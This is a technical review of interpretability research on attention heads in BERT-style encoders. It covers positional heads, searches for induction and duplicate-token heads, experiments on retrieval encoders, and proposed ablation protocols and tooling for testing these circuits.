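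*AttentionViz* also shows a next-token pattern in a BERT head labelled layer 3, head 9. It calls the first layer of a vision model "layer 0", so this BERT head is probably in the fourth layer, where Clark and colleagues list no next-token head above 50%. The two papers could easily be using different versions of BERT or different standards for what counts as a pattern. Both the model version and the layer numbering are worth checking before looking up a published head.

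The pattern is different at longer distances. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, plotted each head's attention by relative position in 1,800 short texts. They divided the total attention at each offset by how often that offset occurred, because distant pairs are rarer in short texts. Early layers drew more on tokens to the left and later layers more on tokens to the right. German and Arabic versions of BERT had the same trend.

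This is consistent with the table above, even though most of the next-token heads there are in the first three layers and half of the previous-token heads are in layers 7 and 8. Pascual and colleagues summarise each layer by the average offset of its attention, so a head that attends broadly to the distant left shifts the result far more than a head that attends one place to the right. A leftward lean in the early layers is therefore not evidence of previous-token heads there.

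Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, sorted the 384 heads of the larger BERT model into four groups by how far they attend. They classed 25.56%, or about 98 heads, as "diagonal", meaning they attend mostly at short range. This figure doesn't count previous-token and next-token heads specifically, because the method divides each text into 16 distance windows and combines left and right. In a 160-token text, the nearest window spans about ten tokens on either side.

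No one seems to have published a count of previous-token and next-token heads in RoBERTa, DeBERTa or newer encoders comparable to Clark and colleagues' count. The nearest result for RoBERTa is in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022), which summarises whether attention is mostly local or global but does not distinguish the previous token from the next one. In the same paper, RoBERTa was comparatively robust when every position number shifted by the same amount, which fits with attention that depends on relative position. Running the offset score on these models would take little effort and would fill the gap.

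### Translation encoders

Voita and colleagues found similar heads in encoders trained to translate English into Russian, German and French. These encoders have 48 heads in six layers and read the source sentence in both directions, but they are not trained to fill in masked words. For every head that passed the 90% rule, the largest attention weight averaged above 0.8. Positional heads also tended to be among those that contributed most to the translation, as measured by tracing the output back through the network.

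Voita and colleagues tested which heads were dispensable by adding an adjustable gate to each head and training the encoder further with a penalty on open gates. On film subtitles, they removed 44 of the 48 heads with a loss of only 0.25 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Positional and syntactic heads were among the last removed. But with few heads left, some positional heads also began to track syntax, so a head that remained wasn't necessarily still needed for its original role.

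Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, fixed seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer to attend by position alone and let the model learn the eighth. Their six-layer English-to-German model scored 24.63 BLEU, against 25.02 with all heads learned. With small training sets, fixed heads improved translation by up to 3 BLEU.

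These models show that a head can have a perfect offset score and still contribute little to translation quality. By design, one fixed head puts all its weight on the previous token, another on the next and another on the current one. In the English-to-German model, disabling the previous-token head lowered the score by 3.05 BLEU, and disabling the next-token head lowered it by 2.08. Disabling the current-token head raised it by 0.12, perhaps because the residual stream already contains the current token.

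### The pattern came first in encoders

Researchers described previous-token heads in encoders, including BERT, before Elhage and colleagues described the induction circuit in decoders in 2021. Voita and colleagues and Clark and colleagues both reported the attention pattern in 2019, and Raganato and colleagues cite work on translation encoders from 2018. In their survey of decoder research, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) credit Clark and colleagues' BERT study for positional heads.

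The idea that such a head supplies information to a later matching head came from research on decoders. The 2019 encoder studies examined where heads attend, whether they track syntax and, in the translation models, how much the output depends on them, but they did not test this idea.

### Showing that a head supplies a later match

An offset score doesn't measure what a head writes or which later heads use it. A previous-token head might help BERT join word pieces or recognise short phrases without taking part in induction. Its output might also be hard to trace to a single word. Pascual and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to a head's output. After four layers, these contributions had a correlation below 0.5 with the attention weights for most heads, because each position by then holds a mixture of information from the whole text. A layer-8 head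 that attends one place to the left copies from that mixture, and the previous word may be only a small part of it.

Removing heads provides causal evidence, but the experiment has to be specific. When Guan and colleagues removed all the diagonal heads from a BERT model trained to answer questions, its accuracy fell from 82.85% to 4.59%. Removing a similar number of heads with broad attention lowered it only to 79.92%. The model clearly needs short-range attention, but the experiment shows little about what any of the removed heads did, because without them the model could no longer do its task at all.

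A better ablation replaces the output of one or a few heads with their average output on text without repeats. It then compares how well the model fills masks in repeated random tokens and in a control text. If induction depends on the head, repetition should help the model less after the ablation. Besides the random-head control described earlier, a useful comparison from Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* is to remove every head in the same layers. Catruna and Radoi ran the mean-ablation test on small masked models, where removing a single neighbour head caused a large drop.

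Even when ablating a head causes a specific drop in performance, the drop alone cannot identify which later heads use its output, because that output normally reaches every later layer. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), for example, the decoder Gemma 2 has to infer from its prompt that every sum should be one too high. Ablating its previous-token heads almost completely restored ordinary addition, which shows only that the off-by-one behaviour depends on those heads.

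To show that the two heads are linked, the experimenter has to examine the later one. The simplest check is to remove the earlier head and see whether the later head's attention from the mask to the aligned token falls. Path patching is a stricter test. In an encoder, it should target the query at the mask and the key at the aligned token separately. If the model is simple enough, the experimenter can also split the later head's attention score into contributions from earlier components, as Catruna and Radoi did. A large term with the same neighbour head on both the query and key sides is direct evidence of composition.

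The choice of text can make the test more specific. If the mask and the aligned token have only their left neighbours in common, removing the previous-token head should nearly eliminate the later head's attention to the aligned token, while removing the next-token head should have much less effect. If they have only their right neighbours in common, the results should reverse. Removing a head that only supports the model's general functioning would not produce this pattern.

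The heads that Clark and colleagues listed in BERT are natural places to start, but a head's output reaches only later layers. A matching head in layer 5, for example, could use the previous-token heads in layers 2 and 4 and the next-token heads in layers 1 to 3, but not those in layers 6 to 8.

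## Searching BERT for induction with repeated random tokens

An induction circuit also needs a later head that finds the aligned token and copies it to the mask. The only direct search for such heads in BERT seems to be *Exploring Induction Heads*, an undated project page by Cynthia Chen and Catherine Yeh at Harvard. They found several heads in BERT's last layers that attend from the mask to the aligned token, as an induction head should. Their only evidence is attention patterns, so it is still unknown whether these heads copy the token or whether BERT relies on them.

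### How the search worked

Chen and Yeh generated 200 random tokens, repeated them in the same order, and masked one random token in the second copy. For every head, they recorded the attention from the mask to the aligned token, 200 places to the left, and to the tokens just before and after it. They averaged each measurement over 50 trials and called the result an induction score. For the aligned token, the score is

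$$S = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{t=1}^{50} A^{(t)}_{m_t,\,m_t-200}$$

where $m_t$ is the masked position in trial $t$.

This adapts a standard decoder test. In *FlexModel*, Choi, Asif and colleagues (2023) searched the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for induction heads using 50 random tokens followed by the same 50, and averaged the attention 49 places back. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 tokens and measures attention 999 places back. Both distances are one less than the length of the copy, to match the decoder's target. A decoder run gives a measurement at almost every position in the second copy, while each of Chen and Yeh's runs gives only one.

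As an example with invented numbers, suppose a head puts 0.60 of its attention on the aligned token in 35 trials and 0.02 in the other 15. Its score is

$$\frac{35 \times 0.60 + 15 \times 0.02}{50} = 0.426$$

Uniform attention over roughly 400 tokens would give 1/400, or 0.0025, so this head scores about 170 times the baseline. The score is an average attention weight, so 0.426 doesn't mean a 43% chance that the head is an induction head, although Chen and Yeh describe the score as that likelihood. A head that put exactly 0.426 on the aligned token in every trial would get the same score as one whose weight varied widely around that average, so the individual trials are worth plotting.

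### What the heads attended to

Chen and Yeh also tried shuffling the second copy and, separately, using the three-copy input described earlier, with the mask in the middle copy. They published heatmaps rather than numbers, so "strong" and "faint" below are their descriptions.

| Input | Attention from the mask to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies in the same order | The aligned token | Several strong heads, all in the last three layers |
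| Two copies in the same order | The token before the aligned token | One strong head, L9H9 |
| Two copies in the same order | The token after the aligned token | One strong head, L8H2 |
| Second copy shuffled | The token that followed the mask's left neighbour in the first copy | Faint scores in the same late heads |
| Second copy shuffled | The token that preceded the mask's right neighbour in the first copy | Faint scores in the same late heads |
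| Three copies | The aligned tokens on the left and right | The same late heads, with attention spread across both |

The main results appear to come from the 12-layer BERT. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, which is the tenth layer if the numbering starts from zero, as it usually does in this notation. The neighbour heads that Clark and colleagues listed are all in the first eight layers, so the late heads could use the output of any of them.

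L9H9 and L8H2 attend to the wrong token for simple copying. When BERT fills the gap in "red fox ran home and red fox MASK home", a head like L9H9 would attend from the mask to the earlier "fox" instead of "ran", the token to copy. One possible explanation is that a previous-token head has written "fox" at the mask, and L9H9 matches this to "fox" elsewhere. This is an easier match than the full circuit needs, because the earlier "fox" position already encodes "fox". The "fox" beside the mask would match too, so a follow-up should also record the attention there.

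Attending to "fox" could still help BERT predict "ran". L9H9 could copy "ran" from the "fox" position, where a next-token head had stored it (V-composition), or it could copy the position number of "fox" for a later head to use, as in GPT-2's position-based circuit. Removing L9H9 could distinguish between the two. If L9H9 copies the position number, later heads should attend less to the aligned token. If it copies "ran", the logit of "ran" should fall even if the later heads' attention stays the same.

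The shuffled test checks whether one matching neighbour is enough. Suppose the first copy is "red fox ran home and slept" and the shuffled copy is "home fox MASK slept ran and", with "red" hidden. The mask is between "fox" and "slept". In the first copy, "ran" came after "fox" and "and" came before "slept". A head that matches neighbours therefore has two weak candidates, "ran" and "and", neither correct. We would expect faint scores if the head combines evidence from both sides, because each candidate matches on only one side.

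The three-copy result suggests that these heads can find a source in either direction, as the encoder definition allows.

Chen and Yeh repeated the standard test on four other sizes of BERT. In Small (4 layers of 8 heads), Medium (8 layers of 8) and Large (24 layers of 16), the high-scoring heads were again in the later layers. The smallest model, Tiny, has only two layers of two heads, too few to show much about where such heads tend to form.

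Chen and Yeh suggest that induction heads appear late because they directly predict the output, and late heads have less distance over which to pass information. But the circuit does not require a late position. Catruna and Radoi found induction heads in the second layer of small masked models, and Choi and colleagues found their candidates in the middle layers of Llama 2. The late position in BERT is also consistent with another explanation of what these heads do, which is that BERT has already predicted the hidden token by then and the head simply attends to an identical one.

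### Weaknesses in the design

The copies are always 200 tokens apart, so a head could use the fixed-distance shortcut. This seems unlikely in BERT, because a distance of exactly 200 tokens has no particular use in ordinary text. The shuffled test is also evidence against it. A head that put half its attention exactly 200 places back would score 0.5 on the standard test. In shuffled text, the token Chen and Yeh measured would be at that distance in only about one trial in 200, so the same head would average about 0.0025. That equals the uniform baseline and would probably be invisible on a heatmap. The faint scores therefore suggest some matching, although it is hard to judge how much without numbers.

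A head might also find the answer by elimination. In the standard test, every token is visible twice except the one that BERT has to predict, which is visible only once. If earlier heads mark the tokens that have a duplicate, a later head could attend to the one unmarked token without comparing any neighbours. Shuffling preserves this clue, so in the example above, a head that worked by elimination would attend to "red", the correct answer. However, Chen and Yeh did not report attention to the hidden token's earlier copy in the shuffled text.

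The three-copy test uses three copies of 200 tokens, or 600 in total, but BERT accepts at most 512. Chen and Yeh do not explain how they handled this. They could have shortened each copy to 170 tokens, which would total exactly 512 with the [CLS] and [SEP] tokens. If their software instead cut off the end of the input, only 110 tokens of the third copy would remain, and 45% of the positions that could be masked in the middle copy would have no aligned token to their right. The heads' attention to the right would then look weaker than it is.

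Chen and Yeh did not measure copying, which is the largest gap, and they left ablation to future work. They did not report whether BERT predicted the masked token correctly in the repeated text, although they found that it predicts masked tokens in ordinary articles better with more context.

Work on GPT-2 small shows that the missing copying test can change how heads rank. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identifies two induction heads that are among the model's five highest scorers on attention. To check copying, it takes the dot product of each head's output with the unembedding vector of the token that should come next. By this measure, both heads contribute to the right prediction, but they rank only among the top 20 of the model's 144 heads. Several heads that the paper's main analysis identifies as copying people's names also promote the next token in repeated random text. Attention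 scores are therefore good for finding candidate heads but poor for ranking their contributions.

### A stronger test

No one seems to have published a follow-up to this search in BERT, or a comparable one in RoBERTa, DeBERTa or a newer text encoder. The following protocol would fix most of the problems above, and it can run on an ordinary computer because BERT is small.

A suitable input has two copies of the same 100 random tokens, separated by 0 to 200 other random tokens. The distance between aligned tokens then varies from 100 to 300, and the input always fits within BERT's limit. Each trial's score should use that trial's distance. Some trials should use shorter copies that are closer together, because Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on 128-token sequences for 90% of its training steps. BERT may be worse at matching tokens over distances that were rare in training.

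The random tokens within a copy, including those in the gap, should all be different, because a neighbour that appears in two places makes it unclear which source a head should attend to. They should also exclude special and unused vocabulary entries. Choi and colleagues sampled with replacement, which is mostly harmless for 50 tokens. With 200 tokens and BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000, nearly half of all sequences would contain an accidental repeat.

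Masking several tokens at once makes elimination much less useful. With ten masks there are ten unpaired tokens in the other copy, and a head can match each mask to its source only by using the neighbours or the position. Each mask should have at least two visible tokens on each side, because Catruna and Radoi found that matches two places away nearly doubled the induction score in their models. The first and last tokens of each copy are best left visible, since one of their neighbours differs between the copies. Half the trials should put the masks in the first copy, so that the source is on the right.

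Every trial also needs a control that replaces the source copy with fresh random tokens and keeps everything else the same, including the mask positions. A head that attends by distance alone will put as much attention on the source position in the control as in the repeated text. Subtracting the control score therefore leaves the attention that depends on the repeat.

Before examining any heads, the experimenter should check that BERT uses the repeat at all. A suitable measure is the gain in log-probability for the correct token:

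$$G = \log p(\text{correct} \mid \text{repeat}) - \log p(\text{correct} \mid \text{control})$$

If BERT gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 with the repeat and 1 in 30,000 without it, $G$ is $-0.5 - (-10.3)$, or 9.8 nats. If $G$ is close to zero, there is no induction behaviour to explain, and the attention scores have little meaning. Choi and colleagues made a similar check on Llama 2 by plotting the loss at each token of the repeated sequence next to the heads' scores.

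The next step is to remove the highest-scoring heads by replacing each one's output with its average on the control text. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* removes heads cumulatively, starting with the highest scores, and the same approach suits BERT. Chen and Yeh suggest that backup heads may take over when the main ones are removed. If removing one head has no effect but removing eight has a large one, backup heads are a likely reason.

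Comparison heads are harder to choose in BERT than in a large decoder. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* chooses random heads from outside the top 300 by induction score. This rule would leave no heads in the 12-layer BERT, which has only 144. It would leave 84 in the larger BERT, but they might come mostly from early layers, where removing a head can affect every later layer. A fairer comparison would use low-scoring heads from the same layers as the candidates. The last three layers of the 12-layer model have 36 heads, which should be enough for several random sets.

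Suppose that removing five candidate heads lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.6 to 0.05, while removing five random heads from the same layers lowers it to 0.55. If the control doesn't change, $G$ falls from 9.8 to 7.3 nats in the first case and to 9.7 in the second. This would be good evidence that BERT needs the candidates for repeated text. But the drop in $G$ could also come from general damage, which the control might not reveal because its predictions are already close to chance and have little room to get worse. The experimenter should also measure how the same ablations affect predictions of masked tokens in ordinary text without long repeats.

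Finally, as in the decoder check described earlier, the same code should find induction heads in GPT-2 once the target moves to the decoder's position.

### Software for the experiment

TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying the internals of transformers, includes a class for BERT called HookedEncoder. According to the library's *Hooked Encoder* documentation, the class provides access points ("hooks") throughout the model, lets users save the internal activations from a run, and multiplies out the QK and OV matrices for every head. The protocol needs attention weights, ablations and the model's logits, and HookedEncoder supports all three.

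HookedEncoder loads only BERT models with a masked-language-model head, so it won't load RoBERTa or DeBERTa. It also leaves out dropout (randomly switching off units during training), which matters for fine-tuning but not for testing a finished model. According to a warning in the TransformerLens (2025) source code, BERT support is experimental and has not yet been tested on real research tasks, so it is sensible to check that HookedEncoder gives the same logits as the original model on a few sentences.

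LayerNorm, which rescales the vector at each position and multiplies it by learned weights, needs the most care. GPT-style models apply it before each attention layer and MLP, and TransformerLens can merge its learned weights into the matrices that follow. BERT applies it after them, and HookedEncoder does not merge the weights. BERT also has an extra output layer between the last residual stream and the unembedding. A product such as $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ leaves out both LayerNorm and this output layer, so it is a rougher guide to copying in BERT than in GPT-2. Ablation avoids the problem because it runs the whole model.

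The library has since added TransformerBridge, an interface that wraps the original Hugging Face model instead of reimplementing it (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). This removes one source of error, and it is now the recommended interface for new work. The bridge keeps the original weights unless the user asks for processing, while the older GPT-style loader merged LayerNorm weights by default. Experimenters comparing BERT with a decoder should check that both models' weights were processed the same way, since this can affect analyses of individual heads' effects on logits, according to the TransformerLens migration guide.

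In May 2026, the TransformerLens list of supported architectures included BERT but not RoBERTa, DeBERTa or ModernBERT. Users can add a missing model by writing an adapter that maps the model's parts onto the library's standard components. *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains how to do this without changing the library. Users who need only attention weights can use Hugging Face's own code, but they have to select its "eager" attention setting because the faster default does not return the weights.

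### Choosing a model

The 12-layer BERT is the obvious place to start because Chen and Yeh have already named candidate heads. ModernBERT, a newer family of encoders, accepts 8,192 tokens (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024, *Finally, a Replacement for BERT*), so it has room for longer repeats, such as three copies of a 200-token sequence.

The Ettin models are probably the best ones for comparing encoders with decoders. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, trained encoders and decoders in matching pairs on up to 2 trillion tokens of the same public data. Within each pair, the models have the same shape and training recipe, and differ only in the attention mask and the training task. If we found induction heads in an Ettin decoder with the standard test but none in the paired encoder with the adapted test, differences in data or size could not explain the result.

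| Ettin size | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| 32M | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| 68M | 19 | 8 | 152 |
| 150M | 22 | 12 | 264 |
| 400M | 28 | 16 | 448 |
| 1B | 28 | 28 | 784 |

The 17M pair is small enough to test every head separately, and the 68M encoder has only slightly more heads than the 12-layer BERT. However, TransformerLens may support only the decoders. According to a copy of its change log on GitCode, the developers added an adapter for the Ettin decoders in mid-2026 and checked it on the 17M and 1B models. An experimenter may have to write one for the encoders.

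Unlike BERT, ModernBERT and Ettin use sliding-window attention in some layers (the Hugging Face documentation for *ModernBERT Decoder* confirms this for the decoder version). A head in one of these layers can attend only to nearby tokens. If the copies are further apart than the window allows, the head must score zero, even if it would score higher at a shorter distance. The test should therefore include distances inside and outside the window, and results for sliding-window layers should be reported separately from those for other layers.

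These models also use rotary position embeddings, which encode position by rotating the queries and keys. BERT instead adds a position vector to the residual stream. Without that vector, a head like L9H9 has no position number to copy from the earlier "fox", so this form of induction is less likely. If the Ettin encoders had heads that attend to the aligned token but none that attend just before or after it, that would suggest L9H9 and L8H2 depend on BERT's position embeddings.

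Weller and colleagues also released 236 checkpoints of each model, one for every 8.5 billion training tokens. The checkpoints could show whether neighbour heads form before the heads that attend to aligned tokens. They may be too far apart to show this for the decoders, since Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The encoders might form theirs later, because they predict only 30% of the tokens for most of their training. After 8.5 billion tokens, an encoder has made about 2.6 billion predictions and the matching decoder nearly 8.5 billion.

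The suite also includes decoders that Weller and colleagues later trained as encoders, for 50 billion tokens at most sizes. Comparing one of these with the original decoder could show whether existing induction heads begin to use the text on the right. The test needs a small change, because these models predict a masked token from the output one position to its left. If the mask is at position $m$ and the copies are $P$ tokens apart, the relevant attention weight is $A_{m-1,\,m-P}$. Measuring attention from the mask itself, as in BERT, could miss the head.

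## Telling induction from matching identical tokens

The main false positive in a search for induction heads is a duplicate-token head, which attends from a visible token to another occurrence of the same token. In "red fox ran home and red fox ran home", such a head can link the second "ran" to the first in a single layer because both positions start with the same embedding. Masking the second "ran" makes this match impossible, so a head needs the neighbour information described earlier to find the first.

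In a decoder, a duplicate-token head at the second "fox" attends to the first "fox", while an induction head attends to the "ran" after it. In an encoder, both attend to the aligned token, so they produce the same diagonal stripe on an attention map. They differ in whether the attending position is visible (duplicate-token) or masked (induction).

### A six-token example

Take the input "red fox ran red MASK ran", in which the copies are three tokens apart. There are three aligned pairs, or six attention weights if we count both directions. The weights below are invented:

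| From | To | Duplicate-token head | Induction head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 red | 4 red | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 2 fox | 5 MASK | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 3 ran | 6 ran | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 4 red | 1 red | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| **5 MASK** | **2 fox** | **0.05** | **0.80** |
| 6 ran | 3 ran | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Average of all six | | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Masked query only | | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Averaging over all pairs ranks the duplicate-token head first, although it puts almost no attention on the token needed for the prediction. Longer repeats make this worse. With copies of 20 tokens and one mask, the same weights give averages of 0.81 for the duplicate-token head and 0.12 for the induction head. The pattern-matching part of Pomerants and colleagues' protein score has the same weakness, as noted earlier.

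An induction head might also match neighbours when it attends from visible tokens, and it would then score well on both measures. A high average is therefore compatible with induction but is not evidence for it.

At a masked position, the query of a head that matches only identity contains the mask embedding, so its best match is the mask itself or another mask. If a test masks several tokens at once, the amount of attention from one mask to the others is worth recording as a clue that a head is of this kind.

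### Duplicate-token heads in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues described duplicate-token heads in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which traces how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. These heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Later heads use this information to shift attention away from "John", which leaves "Mary" as the answer. *Talking Heads* (2024) classifies one of the connections between these heads as V-composition.

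To test the role outside such sentences, Wang and colleagues repeated 100 random tokens once and computed two averages over the positions $i$ in the second copy:

$$\text{Duplicate} = \text{mean}_i\, A_{i,\,i-100} \qquad \text{Induction} = \text{mean}_i\, A_{i,\,i-99}$$

The induction and duplicate scores differ by one position. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 (layer.head, both counted from zero) were among the top three on the duplicate score. In an encoder, the duplicate formula measures identity matching at visible positions and becomes the induction formula at masked ones, so it is worth reporting each head's score on both kinds of position.

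Tests on random tokens can miss some duplicate-token heads. In ordinary text, head 0.10 attends from a repeated name to its earlier occurrence, but it did not stand out on the random sequences. Ferrando and colleagues define duplicate-token heads as attending to previous occurrences of the current token. For an encoder, the definition should also include later occurrences.

A head's output could also help to separate the roles, since an induction head should raise the logit of the token it attends to. In the sentences about Mary and John, the duplicate-token heads seem to pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name. When Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of these heads together with those of the induction heads, altering the position information had at least 88% of the effect of patching the later heads directly, while changing only the name had less than 8%. For lack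 of time, they did not check the weights to see whether the duplicate-token heads' QK circuits respond to identical tokens or whether their OV circuits copy position.

These heads affect the model's output. Wang and colleagues isolated a circuit of 26 heads that gives the right name a logit about 3.1 higher than the wrong one. Without heads 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0, this difference fell to 0.6.

Duplicate-token heads can be part of an induction circuit. In GPT-2's position-based version, the earlier head that links the second "Marta" to the first acts as a duplicate-token head. An encoder with position embeddings could do something similar. In "red fox ran home and red fox MASK home", a duplicate-token head at the second "fox" copies the position of the first, which is 2. A previous-token head then carries that position to the mask, and a third head attends one place further on, to position 3. Removing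 the duplicate-token head would damage BERT's predictions on repeated text, even though this head never attends from the mask to the aligned token. The two roles therefore can't be distinguished by ablation alone.

### Same-token heads in a search encoder

The most detailed evidence of duplicate-token heads in a text encoder comes from Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024), in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*. They studied TAS-B, a search model based on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. TAS-B has six layers of 12 heads. It encodes the query and the document separately and scores the document's relevance by taking the dot product of the two vectors.

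A document should usually score higher if it contains a query term more often. For the query "average snowfall nyc", Chen and colleagues added "snowfall" to the end of a document and made a second version that ended in the filler word "a" instead. They ran the model on the filler version, replaced one head's output with its output from the "snowfall" version, and measured how much of the difference in score came back:

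$$R = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{filler}}}{s_{\text{term}} - s_{\text{filler}}}$$

If the filler version scores 100, the "snowfall" version 104 and the patched run 103, then $R$ is 0.75. The test set had 100 queries, each paired with 100 documents. Chen and colleagues chose the queries whose scores changed most when they added a term, so the results come from cases where repetition has an unusually large effect.

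Heads 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8 stood out. Patching all four together recovered slightly more than the whole difference. They had a large effect on the top 10% of documents for each query and almost none on the bottom 10%, which suggests that they strengthen an existing sign of relevance. Ablating them also clearly reduced performance.

Only heads 0.9 and 1.6 behaved like duplicate-token heads, with the added term attending mainly to its other occurrences in the document. Head 0.9 is in the first layer and can use only the embeddings, so identity matching needs no earlier head. Heads 2.3 and 3.8 did not attend to the duplicates. Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads combine the earlier heads' outputs into a broader relevance signal, but did not test that link with path patching.

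### A correction and two reproductions

After publication, Chen and colleagues found a bug in their plotting code and issued a corrected version. The same four heads still stood out, with slightly smaller effects. The original paper reported that patching heads 0.9 and 1.6 at the duplicate tokens alone raised the score by more than 75%. Chen and colleagues dropped this figure from the corrected version and acknowledged that the patching results no longer separate the early heads from the middle heads as clearly. The case for calling 0.9 and 1.6 duplicate-token heads now rests mostly on their attention patterns.

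Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, repeated the experiment and found the same four heads. van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, noticed that the original code put the filler word in the wrong place. After they fixed this, head 3.8 no longer stood out:

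| Head | Attends to the repeated term | Chen and colleagues | Savolainen and colleagues | van Marken and Petcu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | Large effect | Large effect | Large effect |
| 1.6 | Yes | Large effect | Large effect | Large effect |
| 2.3 | No | Large effect | Large effect | Large effect |
| 3.8 | No | Large effect | Large effect | No large effect |

These results are for terms added at the end of a document. When Savolainen and colleagues put the term at the beginning, all heads had effects close to zero, and three of the original four were among the lowest. In van Marken and Petcu's version of this test, heads 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 had a negative effect, although their attention patterns were similar to before. A head can therefore keep attending to duplicates while its effect on the output changes sign. Savolainen and colleagues also found no high-impact heads in Spanish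 and Chinese text, perhaps because TAS-B learned mainly from English.

The model doesn't simply count repetitions, either. Van Marken and Petcu kept adding the same term and found that another copy lowered the score in about 8% of document pairs when the term had already been added once, and in 39% when it had been added ten times.

Chen and colleagues also replaced query terms with filler and found no important heads. This is weak evidence against the four heads, because van Marken and Petcu found that only about 10% of the documents contained a term to replace, so the two versions of the rest were identical.

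### What search models can and cannot tell us about BERT

Other search models also have heads that match tokens. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) examines three models that read the query and document together. Heads in the early and middle layers matched the same token across the two texts, and heads in the last layers matched tokens with similar meanings in context. For most of these heads, the QK circuit favoured pairs of highly similar tokens. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) describes a BERT-based model of the same kind whose "Matching Heads" add up approximate matches for each query term.

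All of these models had further training for search, where matching the words of a query is useful. That training could have created the heads or strengthened weak ones. The models also output relevance scores instead of predictions for masked tokens, and the experiments on TAS-B left every token visible. These experiments show that a BERT-style encoder can contain duplicate-token heads, but not that BERT uses them to fill in masks. A simple next step is to compute the duplicate score for TAS-B and for the DistilBERT model it started from. If heads 0.9 and 1.6 score highly in both, search training did not create them.

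### Controls that separate the roles

The first control is to score only masked queries, as in the last row of the six-token example.

Another control changes the neighbouring tokens but keeps the repeated token, so the text becomes "grey cat ran slowly and red fox ran home". When the second "ran" is visible, a duplicate-token head still attends to the first. When the second "ran" is masked, an induction head has no matching context, and its attention to the first "ran" should fall to the level of a control text without repeats.

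Catruna and Radoi ran a version of this test on their small masked models, measuring predictions instead of attention. When the source shared the hidden token but none of its neighbours, the model gained only 0.03 nats. One matching neighbour on each side raised the gain to 2.28 nats, and two raised it to 4.29. These gains multiply the probability of the correct token by about 1.03, 10 and 73. The test should therefore change at least two tokens on each side.

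The reverse control keeps the neighbouring tokens but changes the matching one, as in "red fox sat home and red fox ran home". When "ran" is visible, a duplicate-token head has no earlier match to attend to from that position. When "ran" is masked, an induction head should still attend from there to position 3 and raise the logit of "sat". This also tests copying, since the head should raise the logit of whichever token is at position 3.

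A late head that matches a token the model has already predicted passes all three controls, giving a false positive. Changing the neighbours would reduce its attention too, because the model could no longer predict the token. The BERT heads that Chen and Yeh found may work this way.

Adding a decoy such as "grey ran slowly" elsewhere in the text can help, because it creates another "ran" with the wrong neighbours. An induction head should not attend to the decoy, while a head that matches the predicted token should divide its attention between both copies of "ran". In the table below, the duplicate-token head attends from a visible token in the last three rows, and the other two heads attend from a mask throughout.

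| Control | Duplicate-token head | Induction head | Late head matching a predicted token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the query token | Attention to the twin falls to near zero | Attention to the aligned token is high | Attention to the aligned token is high |
| Change the neighbours, keep the twin | No change | Attention falls | Attention falls |
| Keep the neighbours, change the twin | Attention falls | Attention stays; the new token's logit rises | Attention stays, because the model now predicts the new token |
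| Add a decoy | Attention splits | Attention stays on the aligned token | Attention splits |

The decoy isn't decisive in late layers, where each vector also contains information about its context. A head that compares whole vectors might prefer the aligned "ran" because its surroundings are more similar. The logit lens is a second check. If "ran" is not yet a leading prediction at the mask just before the head's layer, the head is unlikely to be matching a prediction. If "ran" is already a leading prediction, the experimenter can ablate the earlier heads that copy it to the mask, while leaving the previous-token and next-token heads in place. A late head that matches the prediction should then lose much of its attention to the aligned token, while one that matches neighbours should keep it.

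## Confirming the circuit in small masked models trained from scratch

The BERT experiments leave most steps of the induction circuit untested. Catruna and Radoi tested these steps in much smaller models that they trained themselves. They found that masked models learn the two-sided circuit described earlier, in which previous-token and next-token heads feed later induction heads. The models' behaviour, ablations and weights all support this finding.

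### Matched models

Catruna and Radoi trained decoders and masked models with one to three attention layers and no MLPs. A decoder and a masked model of the same depth differ only in the attention mask and the training objective, so size or shape cannot explain a difference in their induction scores. But the mask and the objective change together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The circuit analysis covers six masked models, three with two layers and three with three layers, each from a separate training run.

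These are masked diffusion language models, which are masked language models trained at many masking rates so that they can generate text. To generate text, the model starts with only mask tokens and fills in a few at a time until none are left. BERT always trains with 15% of tokens selected for prediction, while a masked diffusion model trains on texts with anywhere from almost none to almost all of their tokens masked.

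The training objectives are closely related. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024) shows that the diffusion loss is a weighted average of ordinary masked-language-model losses. If the masking rate $t$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\text{masked } i} -\log p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\Big]\, dt$$

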